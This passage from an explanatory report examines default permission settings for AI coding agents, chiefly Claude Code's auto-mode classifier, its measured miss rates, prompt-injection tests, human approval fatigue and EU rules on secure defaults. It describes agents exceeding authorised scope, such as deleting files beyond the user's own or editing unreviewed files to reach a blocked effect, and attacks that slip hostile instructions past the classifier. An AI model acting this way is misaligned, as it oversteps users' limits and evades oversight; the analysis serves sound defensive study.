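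OpenClaw, the personal agent that takes instructions through messaging apps, has much looser defaults. Its manual says that commands run on the user's machine without approval prompts, and calls this "intentional UX, not a vulnerability by itself". The project assumes that each installation has one trusted operator, so OpenClaw checks who is giving the orders rather than each order. By default, it ignores messages from unknown senders until the owner approves them.

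This would be a reasonable default for an agent that read only its owner's messages. But people also use OpenClaw to handle email and browse the web, and according to its manual, web pages, emails and attachments can carry hostile instructions even if nobody else can message the agent. Approving senders does not stop those instructions. The manual offers a stricter configuration that blocks commands altogether, and suggests having a second agent without tools summarise untrusted material. These are good precautions, but people who never read the manual need them most. OpenClaw does have one strict default that other agents should copy, which stops the agent from using its configuration tool to loosen its own rules on running commands.

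### How auto mode decides

Claude Code first applies the user's rules, but it suspends very broad permissions, such as one that allows every command, because they would let the most dangerous commands skip review. It then automatically approves most read-only actions and edits to files in the project folder, except sensitive files such as the agent's own settings. Nearly everything else goes to the classifier.

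The classifier Anthropic described in March has two stages. The first gives a quick yes or no and leans towards blocking. If it flags an action, the second stage reasons about the same information before deciding. In Anthropic's tests, the first stage alone blocked 8.5% of harmless actions and missed 6.6% of dangerous ones. Both stages together blocked only 0.4% of harmless actions but missed 17% of dangerous ones. Anthropic accepted the higher miss rate in exchange for far fewer interruptions.

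The classifier receives the user's messages, the project's standing instructions and the agent's commands, but not the agent's explanations or the results of its commands. This prevents the agent's explanations from influencing the classifier's decision and keeps hostile text in a web page from reaching the classifier directly. A separate check scans incoming material for prompt injections and warns the agent about them. However, the classifier may lack information it needs. If the agent looks up a list of jobs and cancels number 123, the classifier does not receive the list and cannot determine whose job that was.

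Auto mode has two kinds of block. Soft denials cover destructive actions, such as overwriting a repository's history, and the user can lift one by asking for that exact action, for example with "force-push this branch" rather than "clean up the repo". Hard denials apply whatever the user says in the conversation. The built-in one covers sending private data outside the user's trusted systems, and anyone who wants to do that has to leave auto mode or run the command themselves.

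Claude Code's auto mode pauses and goes back to asking the user after the classifier blocks three actions in a row or 20 in a session. This limit is useful because repeated attempts give the classifier more chances to make a mistake. If it misses 17% of dangerous actions and each attempt is independent, an agent has a 43% chance of getting at least one past it in three attempts (1 − 0.83³). Real attempts are not independent, since the classifier will probably block near-identical commands for the same reason.

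The limit is weaker in unattended runs. In March, these runs stopped when they reached it, but according to the current manual, the blocked action doesn't run and Claude keeps working. This is convenient for overnight jobs but gives an overeager agent more chances to overstep. The classifier does fail safely, because Claude Code blocks the action if the classifier doesn't return a verdict.

### From option to default

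Before auto mode, Claude Code asked before every file edit and command. Anthropic introduced auto mode as an optional preview on 24 March (*Auto mode for Claude Code*, 2026), made it available to all users on 10 July, and made it the default for new sessions on the Pro, Max and Team plans on 14 August. According to *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), the company planned to extend the default to business customers and cloud platforms, and announced in October that most of its other Claude apps would follow.

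In current versions, auto mode is the default for interactive sessions in a terminal or the VS Code editor on every plan. Sessions still start in Manual mode for organisations with special settings for health data. Unattended runs also start in Manual mode unless someone chooses another mode, and they refuse anything that needs approval. A project's settings file cannot switch off all checks, but it can loosen the user's settings. For example, it can start a terminal session in a mode that edits the project's files without asking, even if the user's settings specify Manual mode.

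Auto mode seems like a looser default because actions that used to need a person's approval no longer do. Anthropic's main argument for it is that people approve nearly every prompt, and that most of the 1,053 paid testers in its study approved a dangerous one. It also found that, among real sessions its safety systems had flagged, serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for appeared in 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. This is encouraging, but users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different work.

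### Error rates from 0% to 81%

Published tests of auto mode give wildly different results:

| Test | Harmful actions or attacks that got through | Legitimate actions blocked |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 real actions by Anthropic staff, March | Not measured | 0.4% |
| 52 real overeager actions, March | 17% | Not measured |
| 1,000 artificial data leaks, March | 5.7% | Not measured |
| 128 ambiguous tasks, April | 81% | 31.9% of those reviewed |
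| 720 prompt-injection attempts, July | 0% | Not measured |
| The same 128 ambiguous tasks, November | 54% | 37% |

The 17% miss rate comes from real cases in which an employee had denied an action or someone had flagged it afterwards. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier detected the danger but wrongly classified the action as one the user had agreed to. Because there were only 52 cases, the true rate for actions like these could plausibly be from about 9% to 30%.

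The 81% figure comes from Ji, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Permission Gate*. They built AmPermBench, a set of 128 tasks in which the user's goal is clear but the limits are not, and judged 253 actions. Of these, 36.8% never reached the classifier because they were edits to files in the project folder. The classifier reviewed the other 160 and missed 70.3% of those that went too far.

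When the expected command was unavailable, agents often got the same effect by editing a file, and those edits were not reviewed. If the paint shop kept its prices in a file in the project folder, an agent could change every price this way. This is a real gap, though the test probably exaggerates how often it happens, because agents normally have the commands they need.

Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents*, found that the high miss rates were mainly due to unstated rules. They ran the tasks on the coding agents Claude Code, Codex with Auto-review, and Qwen Code. Of the 143 actions that exceeded what was allowed, 132 broke rules that appeared neither in the user's request nor in anything the agent had read. In one task, the user asked the agent to delete old files from a range of support tickets. The answer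 key allowed it to delete only the user's own files, but the request didn't mention this limit.

A careful colleague might have asked whose files to delete, so these are still useful tests. But they measure whether a classifier can guess an unstated limit. When Yang and colleagues added a sentence stating the limits and resubmitted the same actions, the results improved enormously:

| Product | Missed, original request | Missed, limits stated | Legitimate actions blocked, original request | Legitimate actions blocked, limits stated |
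|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 67% | 8% | 42% | 2% |
| Codex with Auto-review | 92% | 20–26% | 10% | 3% |
| Qwen Code | 80% | 20% | 29% | 2% |

Claude Code's classifier missed 13 of 24 actions (54%) in November's first run and 16 of the same 24 (67%) in this one, so small differences between published rates mean little. Stronger reviewing models did not reliably help. Some errors also remained after the limits were clear. In one run, Auto-review identified 30 medium-risk actions as having little authorisation but approved 16 of them anyway, usually because the damage seemed small or reversible.

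Miss rates are also a poor way to compare products, because they leave out how often each agent tries to take actions it shouldn't. Codex's agent proposed 84 such actions and Claude Code's proposed 24. Unwanted changes remained at the end of 42% of Codex's tasks, 19% of Qwen Code's and 10% of Claude Code's. The Codex test used an older model, GPT-5.5, and Auto-review instead of Codex's default human approval.

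We can learn little about auto mode from the prompt-injection result. Trajectory Labs, which Anthropic hired, tried 72 attacks ten times each on Claude Fable 5, Opus 5 and Sonnet 5 in auto mode, and none succeeded. But with permission checks off, attacks on Anthropic's latest models succeeded only 0.09% of the time on average, or less than once in 720 attempts, so the classifier had almost nothing left to catch. The same attacks succeeded against GPT-5.6 Sol 19.03% of the time with full access and 5.83% with Auto-review, which is better evidence that a reviewer can help.

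Repeating an attack ten times also adds less information than trying ten different ones. If the 72 attacks are a fair sample, up to about 4% of similar attacks could still work. Trajectory Labs developed them against an older model, Opus 4.7, and a real attacker would tailor an attack to the current one. *Claude Code Auto Mode Is Not a Security Boundary* describes how the researcher Rehberger did this in August. The attack got past Opus 5 in auto mode in three of five runs, and a variant had similar results. Those samples are tiny, but they show that the success rate is not zero. Willison (2026), in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, doubts that any classifier could stop a malicious software package whose instructions look like ordinary project setup.

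### Which figures matter for ordinary use?

The 0.4% figure for interruptions is the most relevant one for programmers whose work resembles that of Anthropic's staff, but it may be too low for others. Claude Code blocked about 12% of legitimate actions in Yang and colleagues' tests on banking and workplace messaging tasks. Anthropic reports that about 10% of sessions at the company Gusto included at least one block, though some of those blocks were presumably correct.

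For accidental damage, the best available estimate is that the classifier misses 17% of dangerous actions, although Anthropic has since changed both the rules and the reviewing model. If one in 1,000 reviewed actions were dangerous, the classifier would miss a dangerous action about once in every 5,900 reviews. That rate may be acceptable for code with a saved history, but not for a company's only copy of its customer records. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems.

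The AmPermBench results matter most to people who give vague instructions on systems they share with colleagues. Auto mode may make vague instructions riskier because it encourages Claude to keep working instead of asking clarifying questions. A better default would be for Claude to ask one question about the task's limits before starting a destructive task on a shared system, since a single answer could prevent many errors.

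Users can also state the limits themselves. When Yang and colleagues reran all 128 tasks on each product with the limits in the request, none of the agents proposed an action that went too far. The shop's owner could ask the agent to fix the discount bug in the checkout code and leave the live database alone. Auto mode's classifier enforces limits like this, but it can lose them if Claude Code condenses a long conversation and drops the message that stated them. For something as important as the customer database, the owner should put the restriction in the settings as a deny rule, which does not depend on the conversation.

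## Do people keep the secure settings once they start work?

Under Claude Code's old ask-first default, anyone who wanted fewer questions had to change a setting or approve faster. Approving a dangerous action overrides the default once, and changing the setting overrides it for good. Anthropic published figures on both in August 2026, when it made auto mode the new default:

| What Anthropic measured | Share |
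|---|---|
| Permission prompts that users approved | 97% |
| Plans that users approved | 61% |
| Active command-line users who had written a rule letting some commands run unasked | 49.5% |
| Users who had ever bypassed the checks or clicked "don't ask again" for commands | 62% |
| Interactive sessions that started with the checks off | 25% |

Anthropic takes the 97% approval rate as a sign that many users click without reading. The figure is weak evidence on its own, because if one prompt in 1,000 were dangerous, a perfectly attentive user would approve 99.9% of them. Users do push back on plans, the task outlines Claude presents before starting, but often because they would rather do the job another way, which is seldom a reason to reject a command that runs some tests. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) suggests better signs of inattention, such as review times that shrink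 while the approval rate stays the same, or that don't grow when the action is more complicated, but Anthropic published neither.

The figures on changed settings are more direct, though they mix small overrides with large ones. The 62% includes people who once clicked "don't ask again" for a harmless command. The handwritten rules are more worrying. Anthropic reports that 5% allow any command, and another 43% allow any command that starts an interpreter such as Python. The second kind of rule looks much narrower but permits almost anything, because an interpreter runs whatever code it receives. Anthropic doesn't make clear whether these are percentages of all users or only of those who wrote a rule. In the first case, nearly everyone who wrote a rule had let Claude run almost anything, and in the second, about half had. The share of users with a rule was growing by roughly five percentage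 points every five weeks.

A quarter of sessions started with no checks, even though one way to do this is a start-up option with "dangerously" in its name. Some of those sessions probably ran on disposable machines, where turning the prompts off is sensible, but others probably did not. UpGuard (2026), a security company, examined 18,470 Claude Code settings files that developers had put on the code-sharing site GitHub, and found extensive permissions to download material from the web and to write and delete files without asking. People who publish their settings may be less careful than average, but their files show that the broad rules don't appear only in Anthropic's statistics.

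People loosen the settings further as they gain experience. New users approved everything automatically in about 20% of sessions, according to The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*, and the share rose as they used the product more. Experienced users also interrupt the agent more often, so some may have stopped approving each step and instead watch the work and step in. That could be a good way to supervise an agent, provided they can undo the first bad step.

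Trębacz and colleagues write that before OpenAI introduced Auto-review for Codex, users had to choose between frequent approvals and full access with no oversight. At Gusto, an Anthropic customer, fatigue with approval prompts was pushing engineers to bypass the checks entirely, so the company adopted auto mode.

Overrides contribute to real damage. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 reports of agents harming people's files and found that weaknesses in user review contributed to 105. In 80 of these, the user had let actions through automatically, and in 31 the prompt had not given enough information to judge (a few reports involved both). For example, a prompt to run a set-up script looks routine, but approving it authorises whatever code the script contains. The researchers collected only cases that went wrong, so their counts don't measure how often automatic approval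 ends badly.

### The study of 1,053 testers

Anthropic's best evidence that prompts fail comes from an experiment. It hired 1,053 paid professional testers through a research company for a coding study. They knew that someone was evaluating them but not what for. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command, and the company recorded whether the tester approved it. Nothing dangerous ever ran. Anthropic compared their decisions with auto mode's on the same commands:

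| | Auto mode blocked it | Auto mode allowed it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Tester refused it** | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| **Tester approved it** | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| **Total** | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

The testers caught 13.6% of the dangerous commands and auto mode caught 89%. Together they would have caught 89.6% (943 commands), so a person clicking through the same prompts would have added almost nothing to auto mode. The testers caught 15% of the commands that auto mode blocked but only 5% (six commands) of those it missed. This suggests that the two tend to miss the same commands, though six catches are too few to be sure.

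People also did worse in long sessions. They refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early on and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while auto mode's refusal rate stayed flat. Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so these figures compare different people. Fatigue is the obvious explanation for the drop, but people who click through prompts fastest may also be more likely to reach 50.

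The study has other limits. Anthropic paid for it and had a commercial reason to want the result, since the company reports that business customers who adopt auto mode produce about 25% more pull requests (proposed code changes). The testers worked in an artificial environment where a bad command could not hurt them, which may have made them careless. But they knew they were being evaluated, and the planted command was clearly dangerous, both of which should have helped them catch it. Anthropic also gives no figure for how many harmless commands the testers refused.

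None of this seems likely to reverse the result. Even if developers working on their own projects were four times as vigilant as the testers, they would catch about 54% of such commands, still far below 89%. But the 89% applies to commands chosen because they were clearly dangerous. On tasks with ambiguous limits, Ji and colleagues found that auto mode missed most of the actions that went too far. No comparable figure exists for people on those tasks, so nobody knows whether a human reviewer would have done better.

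Willison accepts that constant requests for approval don't make people behave safely, but points out that auto mode would still have let through 11% of the planted commands. He would rather run agents without access to data or tools that could do harm. The experiment compared a classifier with a long series of approval prompts, so it didn't test that option. A sandbox that removed most of the prompts might have left people alert enough to judge the rest.

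### Harm in flagged sessions

Anthropic compared real sessions in which users approved actions manually with real sessions in auto mode. Its safety systems had flagged the sessions in May and June 2026, and all came from accounts that had agreed to this kind of analysis. A model graded each session from 0 to 10 for how severe the harm was and, separately, for how explicitly the user had asked for the action. Deleting rows from a live database scored 7 for severity. Harm rated 7 or higher that the user had not explicitly requested appeared in 6.3% of manually approved sessions and 2.4% of auto mode sessions. Auto mode had the lower rate at every severity level Anthropic tested.

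Users chose their own mode, and some may have kept the prompts on because they were working on live systems, where mistakes are more serious. Their sessions would then contain more severe harm even if prompts worked as well as the classifier. The comparison could also be biased against auto mode, if the people who chose it were giving Claude longer and riskier jobs.

The percentages also depend on how many sessions the safety systems flagged in each mode. Suppose there were 100,000 manual sessions and 100,000 auto mode sessions, and 63 in each group involved serious unrequested harm. If the systems flagged 1,000 manual sessions and 2,625 auto mode sessions, including all the harmful ones, the rates would be exactly 6.3% and 2.4%, although the modes were equally dangerous. The systems could flag more auto mode sessions if an attempt that the classifier blocks also gets the session flagged.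 Anthropic doesn't report how many sessions it flagged in each mode.

A fairer comparison would randomly assign consenting users to a mode and measure what share of all sessions are harmful. Until someone does that, the flagged sessions are a reason to doubt that manual approval is safer, but only weak evidence that it is more dangerous.

### What developers report about their own approvals

Academic surveys that don't rely on Anthropic's data support a similar conclusion about attention. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents, and 64% said they often approved at least one of seven kinds of action without close review. The share was lowest for reading passwords and other sensitive files (21%) and highest for connecting to the internet or outside services (36%).

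Developers who carefully reviewed most or all of the code an agent wrote were about as likely as other developers to often approve some kind of action without close review (61% compared with 67%, a difference small enough to be chance). Reviewing the code can miss the harm these actions do, because a command can delete data or expose a password without leaving any trace in the finished code.

Of the developers who had heard of a security or privacy problem involving agents, 70% often approved some actions without close review, compared with 43% of those who had not. Heavy users probably hear about more incidents and also get more approval prompts, but the difference remained after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents. More warnings probably won't fix the problem, although this result doesn't show that warnings make people careless.

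Developers who inspected diffs, which list exactly what changed in a file, were less likely to approve destructive commands or access to sensitive files without reading the requests. People seem to check more when they have something specific to look at. *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar result from an experiment with 36 people supervising a coding agent. Participants readily noticed faulty code when a test visibly failed, but often missed hidden defects while feeling confident in their checks. The experiment concerned finished code, not permission prompts, but most prompts also give no visible sign of a problem, because harmful and harmless commands appear in identical boxes.

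In *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) report more encouraging results. They interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115, of whom 107 answered the questions about permissions. Nearly half (47.7%) said they read requests carefully, about a third said they skimmed them, and a fifth said they approved by default. A third also said they had become less careful over time. One interviewee complained that checking defeats the point of a fast tool when "every 10 seconds I have to click something".

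Half of developers say they read carefully, but only one tester in seven caught a clearly dangerous command. Part of the gap may be because some people read a command without understanding it. But people also overstate their own care in self-reports, and Salerno and colleagues think that more people have become careless than admit it. The sample of Wu and colleagues may also make developers look more careful than they are. They dropped 251 of their 583 responses because people had finished too quickly. That probably removed a lot of junk, but perhaps also some real developers who rush through forms and might rush through prompts too.

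Many of Salerno and colleagues' respondents said they would never grant certain permissions. For 61.7% of them, these included access to sensitive data, and for 56.1%, full administrator rights. If people's limits are fixed, it would make sense to ask for them once, in advance, and let software enforce them.

### Do people protect themselves better with their own rules?

*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) tested this idea on 113 people outside the software industry. Each supervised an AI assistant through a simulated day of 18 actions, such as answering email and arranging a trip to the airport. Eleven actions were necessary for the tasks, and the other seven went beyond them, such as reading the user's bank transactions or buying a $25 airport lounge pass.

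One group approved or refused each action. In a second group, a model let eight harmless actions through and passed the participant the other ten, including all seven that went too far. The third group first set a rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and reading private information.

| | Approve every action | Model reviews first | Own rules |
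|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 34 | 44 | 35 |
| Average number of prompts | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
| Average time spent on permissions | 142 seconds | 120 seconds | 129 seconds |
| Out-of-task actions blocked | 60% | 54% | 40% |
| Out-of-task actions approved when the assistant asked | 40% | 46% | 67% |

The people who wrote their own rules had the weakest protection. They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, so they still had to make most decisions during the day. They approved two thirds of the out-of-task actions. Of the 148 such actions that went ahead in this group, people had approved 133 one at a time, and the other 15 ran because of an "allow" rule.

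The mix of useful and unwanted actions explains some of this. Someone who forbids all spending, for example, can't get a taxi to the airport. But none of the tasks required reading private information, so a "never" rule there would not have blocked any of them. Even so, 23 of the 35 participants chose "ask", though they could not have known this in advance. Before the simulated day began, participants had also judged some of the actions as examples. When the assistant later asked the rule-writers about actions they had said it should never take, they approved 24 of 56. In practice, Salerno and colleagues' respondents may be just as willing to approve actions outside the limits they described.

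Yan could not establish why the rule-writers approved more. Selection explains some of the difference, because people who felt strongly chose "never" and so did not get those prompts. But it can't explain all of it, since the group blocked less overall even counting the automatic blocks. Perhaps writing rules made people feel they had already dealt with the risk. Participants in all three groups reported a high level of control.

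The study was short, and participants' decisions had no real consequences. Yan added participants to the rule-writing group after random assignment had ended, though the original random sample, which had only 16 rule-writers, gave a similar result. The difference between the rule-writers and the group with a reviewing model was not statistically reliable after correction for multiple comparisons. The better-supported finding is therefore that rules did worse than approving every action.

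Yan's participants were much more vigilant than Anthropic's testers. Those asked to approve or refuse every action refused 60% of the out-of-task ones, over four times the rate at which the testers refused dangerous commands. They saw only 18 requests, each in plain language, and had no other work to do. The comparison is loose because the actions were so different. For example, 88% of these participants let the assistant phone the airport to confirm a flight, which doesn't seem reckless. The comparison still suggests that people can review an agent's actions reasonably well when there are few of them and each is easy to understand, but neither is usually true of coding agents.

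Yan concludes that "ask" only postpones the decision, so it is not a cautious middle option. An interface could show people how many prompts an "ask" rule will produce before they choose it. It could also suggest narrower rules, such as allowing messages to one familiar recipient while still asking about new ones. Such rules would be a big improvement on the Python rules in Claude Code, which people wrote to avoid one kind of prompt but which covered nearly everything.

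### Macros and passwords

Ordinary software offers two cases in which a company changed a default for millions of people and somebody measured what happened.

Macros are small programs inside Office documents. Criminals used to email documents with malicious macros and persuade the recipient to override the default setting by clicking a button that enabled them. In February 2022, Microsoft announced that it would block macros in files from the internet. It suspended the change in early July and resumed it later that month, Cybersecurity Dive reports. According to Computer Weekly, people could still enable macros, but they had to take extra steps and read more about the risk.

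Proofpoint's *How Threat Actors Are Adapting to a Post-Macro World* reports that attackers' use of macros in email attachments fell by about 66% between October 2021 and June 2022. Much of that fall came before the block on macros had reached everyone, so attackers were evidently preparing for it. The counts also depend heavily on a few large groups. When the gang behind the Emotet malware sent more email in March 2022, the use of one type of macro rose sharply again.

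Over the same months, campaigns using container files (which hold other files, as a ZIP archive does) and Windows shortcuts rose by nearly 175%. Those using shortcut files alone rose by 1,675%. Containers let attackers avoid the block, which relied on the mark Windows puts on files downloaded from the internet, because the mark did not carry over to documents inside a container. In *Are threat actors turning to archives and disk images*, Wixey of Sophos, another security company, describes the same shift. More recently, malicious links have overtaken attachments, according to ITPro's *Malicious URLs overtake email attachments as the biggest malware threat*.

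Proofpoint's percentages don't show whether people were safer overall. If attackers began with 100 macro campaigns and 20 of the other kind, they ended with 34 and 55, so the total fell from 120 to 89. If they began with 100 and 50, the total rose from 150 to about 172. The default closed off one easy attack, and the attackers who could not adapt presumably gave up, but how much harm it prevented in total is unknown.

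The second case is multi-factor login, which includes the two-factor authentication that victims of the Instagram breach had not turned on. Microsoft made it part of the default settings for new business customers in October 2019 because, it said, these customers "won't configure security settings until they've been hacked". By May 2022 the defaults protected more than 30 million organisations. *Raising the Baseline Security for all Organizations in the World* (Weinert, 2022) reports that these organisations suffered 80% less account compromise than Microsoft's business customers as a whole. Weinert, then in charge of identity security at Microsoft, added that "Most tenants simply leave it on". A later, undated page from Microsoft gives a figure of 94% for customers on its free plan.

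The 80% is an imperfect measure of the default's effect, because organisations that joined after 2019 may differ from older ones in size and in how much outdated software they use. But a large effect is quite believable, because multi-factor login directly blocks the use of a stolen password, and Weinert reports that more than 99.9% of hacked accounts did not have it.

Weak defaults lasted just as long. In 2022, Microsoft extended the new settings to older customers, beginning with those who had never changed a security setting. Some of these customers had gone years without protection that was available the whole time.

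### Why one default lasted and the other did not

Microsoft's customers kept their default, while Claude Code's users turned theirs off. The difference probably has more to do with how often each default interrupted people, and who could remove it, than with how much each group cared about security. Multi-factor login asks ordinary users for a second proof of identity only when something about the login warrants it, such as a new device or place. Claude Code prompted its users dozens or hundreds of times a day. Those users could switch the prompts off themselves, whereas only an administrator can remove Microsoft's default for an organisation. The gap between the two rates is striking, although they are not strictly comparable because one counts organisations and the other counts sessions and individual users.

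A somewhat weaker check that people keep can prevent more harm than a stronger one that they turn off. Suppose a strict check catches 95% of dangerous actions, but half of users turn it off. It then catches 47.5% overall. If a looser check catches 85% and 90% of users keep it, it catches 76.5% overall. These numbers are invented, and the totals hold only if dangerous actions are spread evenly among users. If the people who turn off the checks mostly work in sandboxes, the strict default does better than this.

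Companies can easily let an administrator control the setting, as Garner Health did when it made auto mode the default for all 550 of its employees. This doesn't help someone who works alone and is their own administrator, or a hobbyist who opens an Ollama server to the internet to reach it from another room. For them, the restriction has to be narrow. Microsoft's macro block is a good model. It applied only to files from the internet, so a company's own spreadsheets kept working and fewer people had a reason to turn it off. An agent could apply its strictest checks only after reading something written by a stranger.

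Retention rates are good evidence for multi-factor login, because a login code is either right or wrong and the default works as long as it stays on. They would be nearly useless for assessing permission prompts, which work only if somebody exercises judgement. A 97% approval rate could occur even if everyone kept the prompts on and nobody read them. To check whether people read the prompts, a provider would have to plant harmless test commands from time to time, as Anthropic did with its testers, and count how many people notice.

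Providers should also expect attackers to change methods, as they did with macros. If a classifier stops most of the commands that attackers try to trigger with hidden instructions, they have more reason to look for actions it doesn't review, such as most edits to project files in auto mode. A fall in blocked attacks could then mean that the default is working or that attackers have found a way round it. To know which, providers would need to count the damage from attacks by every route.

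## What do laws and standards require of default settings?

Microsoft chose to turn on multi-factor login for its business customers. From 11 December 2027, many companies that sell software in the European Union will have no such choice, because the law will require their products to start with secure settings. Most other rules on AI security are voluntary or don't mention defaults:

| Text | Binding? | What it requires of defaults | Applies from |
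|---|---|---|---|
| EU Cyber Resilience Act | Yes | A secure default configuration | 11 December 2027 |
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Yes | Nothing specific | 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028 |
| EU AI Act, most capable general-purpose models | Yes | Nothing specific | August 2025 |
| EU code of practice for general-purpose models | No | Nothing specific | July 2025 |
| ETSI standard, based on the UK's AI security code | No | A risk assessment when a setting changes | December 2025 |
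| 2023 Guidelines from NCSC and CISA | No | The most secure option | November 2023 |

### The Cyber Resilience Act

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2024/2847 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), usually called the Cyber Resilience Act, covers hardware and software that can connect to a device or network. These products must "be made available on the market with a secure by default configuration", and users must be able to reset them to their original state. The only exception is a product tailor-made for a business customer, if both sides explicitly agree to different terms.

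Several of the Act's other requirements affect defaults. Products must control access, for example with a login, and limit the ways outsiders can reach them. Where automatic security updates are appropriate, they must be on by default and easy to turn off. The maker's instructions must explain how changes to the product can affect the security of data, much like the "loosening guides" that CISA wanted.

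These duties fall on the manufacturer and on any company that puts its own name on someone else's product, or substantially modifies a product and supplies it to others. They do not apply to an operator that only uses the product. Manufacturers that break the rules risk fines of up to €15 million or 2.5% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

The Cyber Resilience Act does not list the settings that count as secure. Each manufacturer has to assess its product's risks and work out which requirements apply. Official standards will give more detail, but cyberresilienceact.eu's *The Commission's Draft Amendment Pushes the CRA's 2026 Harmonised-Standard Deadlines Back* (2026) reports that the European Commission proposed in July to give their drafters two more months. The Commission's *Cyber Resilience Act* page schedules further standards for 30 October 2027, six weeks before manufacturers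 must comply.

A program on the market before 11 December 2027 has to meet the requirement only if its maker substantially modifies it after that date, for example by adding a feature that increases the risk. AI tools gain such features constantly, so most will probably come under the Act quite soon. Even then, the maker need not bring the whole product into line, according to Orrick's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026), a law firm's summary of the Commission's guidance. An unsafe default from 2026 could therefore remain alongside a new feature that complies.

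### When free software is exempt

Many of the programs that run AI models are free and open-source, which means that anyone may read, change and share their code. The Act covers them only when somebody supplies them commercially. That doesn't necessarily mean charging for them, as Orrick explains:

| How the maker supplies open-source software | Status under the Act | Must the default be secure? |
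|---|---|---|
| An individual gives it away and earns nothing from it | Outside the Act | No |
| A company or foundation gives sustained support to software meant for commercial use, but earns nothing from it | Steward | No |
| A company gives away one version and sells an almost identical one | Steward of the free version, manufacturer of the paid one | Only in the paid version |
| A company gives it away to make money from other products or services | Can count as a manufacturer | Yes, if it does |

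A steward must have a written security policy and cooperate with the authorities. If it helps develop the software, it must also report flaws that attackers are exploiting. It cannot be fined under the Act.

The exemption makes sense for volunteers, who might stop sharing their work if they had to meet a manufacturer's obligations. It is harder to justify for a company that also sells a nearly identical version of its free software. People who use the free version are less likely to have security staff, so they need a safe default more than paying customers do.

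A business that builds free software into a product it sells must check that the software does not make the product insecure. If the paint shop's supplier sold a chatbot kit that included a free model server, the supplier would be responsible for the kit's defaults even if the server's author was not.

### What the AI Act leaves out

Article 15 of the EU's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems, such as those that screen job applicants, to resist attacks. These duties will start later than planned. The law firm VdA gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for those built into products.

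Article 15 of the AI Act has no rule on default settings, but the Cyber Resilience Act does. If a high-risk system falls under both laws, its maker can satisfy Article 15's cybersecurity requirements by meeting those of the Cyber Resilience Act, which include secure default settings, and documenting the result. According to Digital Policy Alert's *Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation aligning AI Act cybersecurity requirement*, a further provision aligning the two laws took effect on 2 August 2026.

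It is less clear whether Article 15 protects against a system's own users. The European Union describes the relevant attacks as attempts by "unauthorised third parties" to alter a system's use, behaviour or performance. That description fits prompt injection well but fits jailbreaks badly, because the attacker in a jailbreak is often a paying customer who is authorised to log in.

The AI Act also requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce large-scale risks, test their models against attacks and protect them from theft. The safety and security chapter of the EU's code of practice, which providers can sign to help show that they comply, calls for safeguards that withstand jailbreaks. Its examples include filters, training a model to refuse and limiting access to vetted users. The chapter does not specify whether filters must be on by default. A provider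 could argue, as Google does, that its model's training makes the extra filters unnecessary.

### The voluntary standards

The UK government published its voluntary Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI in January 2025. ETSI, a European standards organisation, then developed it into the standard *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025). National standards bodies had until 30 September 2026 to adopt the standard, but adoption does not oblige companies to follow it.

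In *ETSI sets out new European standard to strengthen AI cyber security*, the trade association techUK traces the standard to both the UK code and the 2023 Guidelines. The Guidelines advise making the most secure option the default, but none of ETSI's provisions mentions defaults. The closest one requires developers and operators to address the security risks of any new or updated setting. If Google had been following the standard in 2024, it would have had to assess the risks before turning Gemini's filters off by default, but it could still have turned them off.

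ETSI's requirements on access are much firmer. An AI system must have only the permissions it needs on other systems, and developers that offer an API must protect it, for example with rate limits. Operators must log what users do.

Most of the standard's provisions on misuse by users are recommendations. It says developers and operators should tell users which uses they prohibit, and developers should check that a model's answers don't give users "unintended influence over the system". Telling adversarial users what is prohibited won't deter many of them, so the rate limits and logs are probably more useful against them.

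Where human oversight is meant to reduce a risk, ETSI requires developers or operators to "design, develop, verify and maintain" technical measures to ensure that it does. This would be demanding if companies took it seriously, because a company that relied on permission prompts would presumably have to check that people read them, for example by planting test commands.

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has a general catalogue of security controls, including one on secure defaults. In August 2025 it proposed adapting the catalogue to AI, including agents that work alone or in groups. Each organisation decides which of its systems the control on defaults applies to, and the catalogue is generally voluntary for private companies.

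### A free model server with no login

If a company gives away a model server like Ollama in a way that counts as commercial, the ordinary install would probably satisfy the Cyber Resilience Act, because it accepts connections only from the same machine, where a login adds little.

The container image, which listens on every address, is harder to justify than the ordinary install, which has a safe default. Orrick reports that the Commission treats variants of a program with different configurations as distinct products, so the maker could not defend the image by pointing to the ordinary install.

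The European Union suggests limiting a product to "trusted environments" as a way to deal with risks when a security requirement does not apply, for instance because it is incompatible with the nature of the product. The maker could not easily use this to defend an image meant only for trusted networks, because a model server can have a login. The risk assessment must also cover "reasonably foreseeable use", which includes use outside trusted networks, since many published scans have found open Ollama servers.

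The Act puts no duty on an operator who opens an ordinary install to the internet. EU data protection law applies if the server holds customers' personal data, and it forbids default settings that expose such data to an unlimited number of people. A hobbyist whose open server holds no personal data would break none of the rules described here, even if spammers used it.

### A hosted model with its filters off

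The Cyber Resilience Act does not normally cover a model that runs on the provider's computers. The law firm Addleshaw Goddard explains that an app installed on a phone is a product under the Act, but a web application used only through a browser usually is not.

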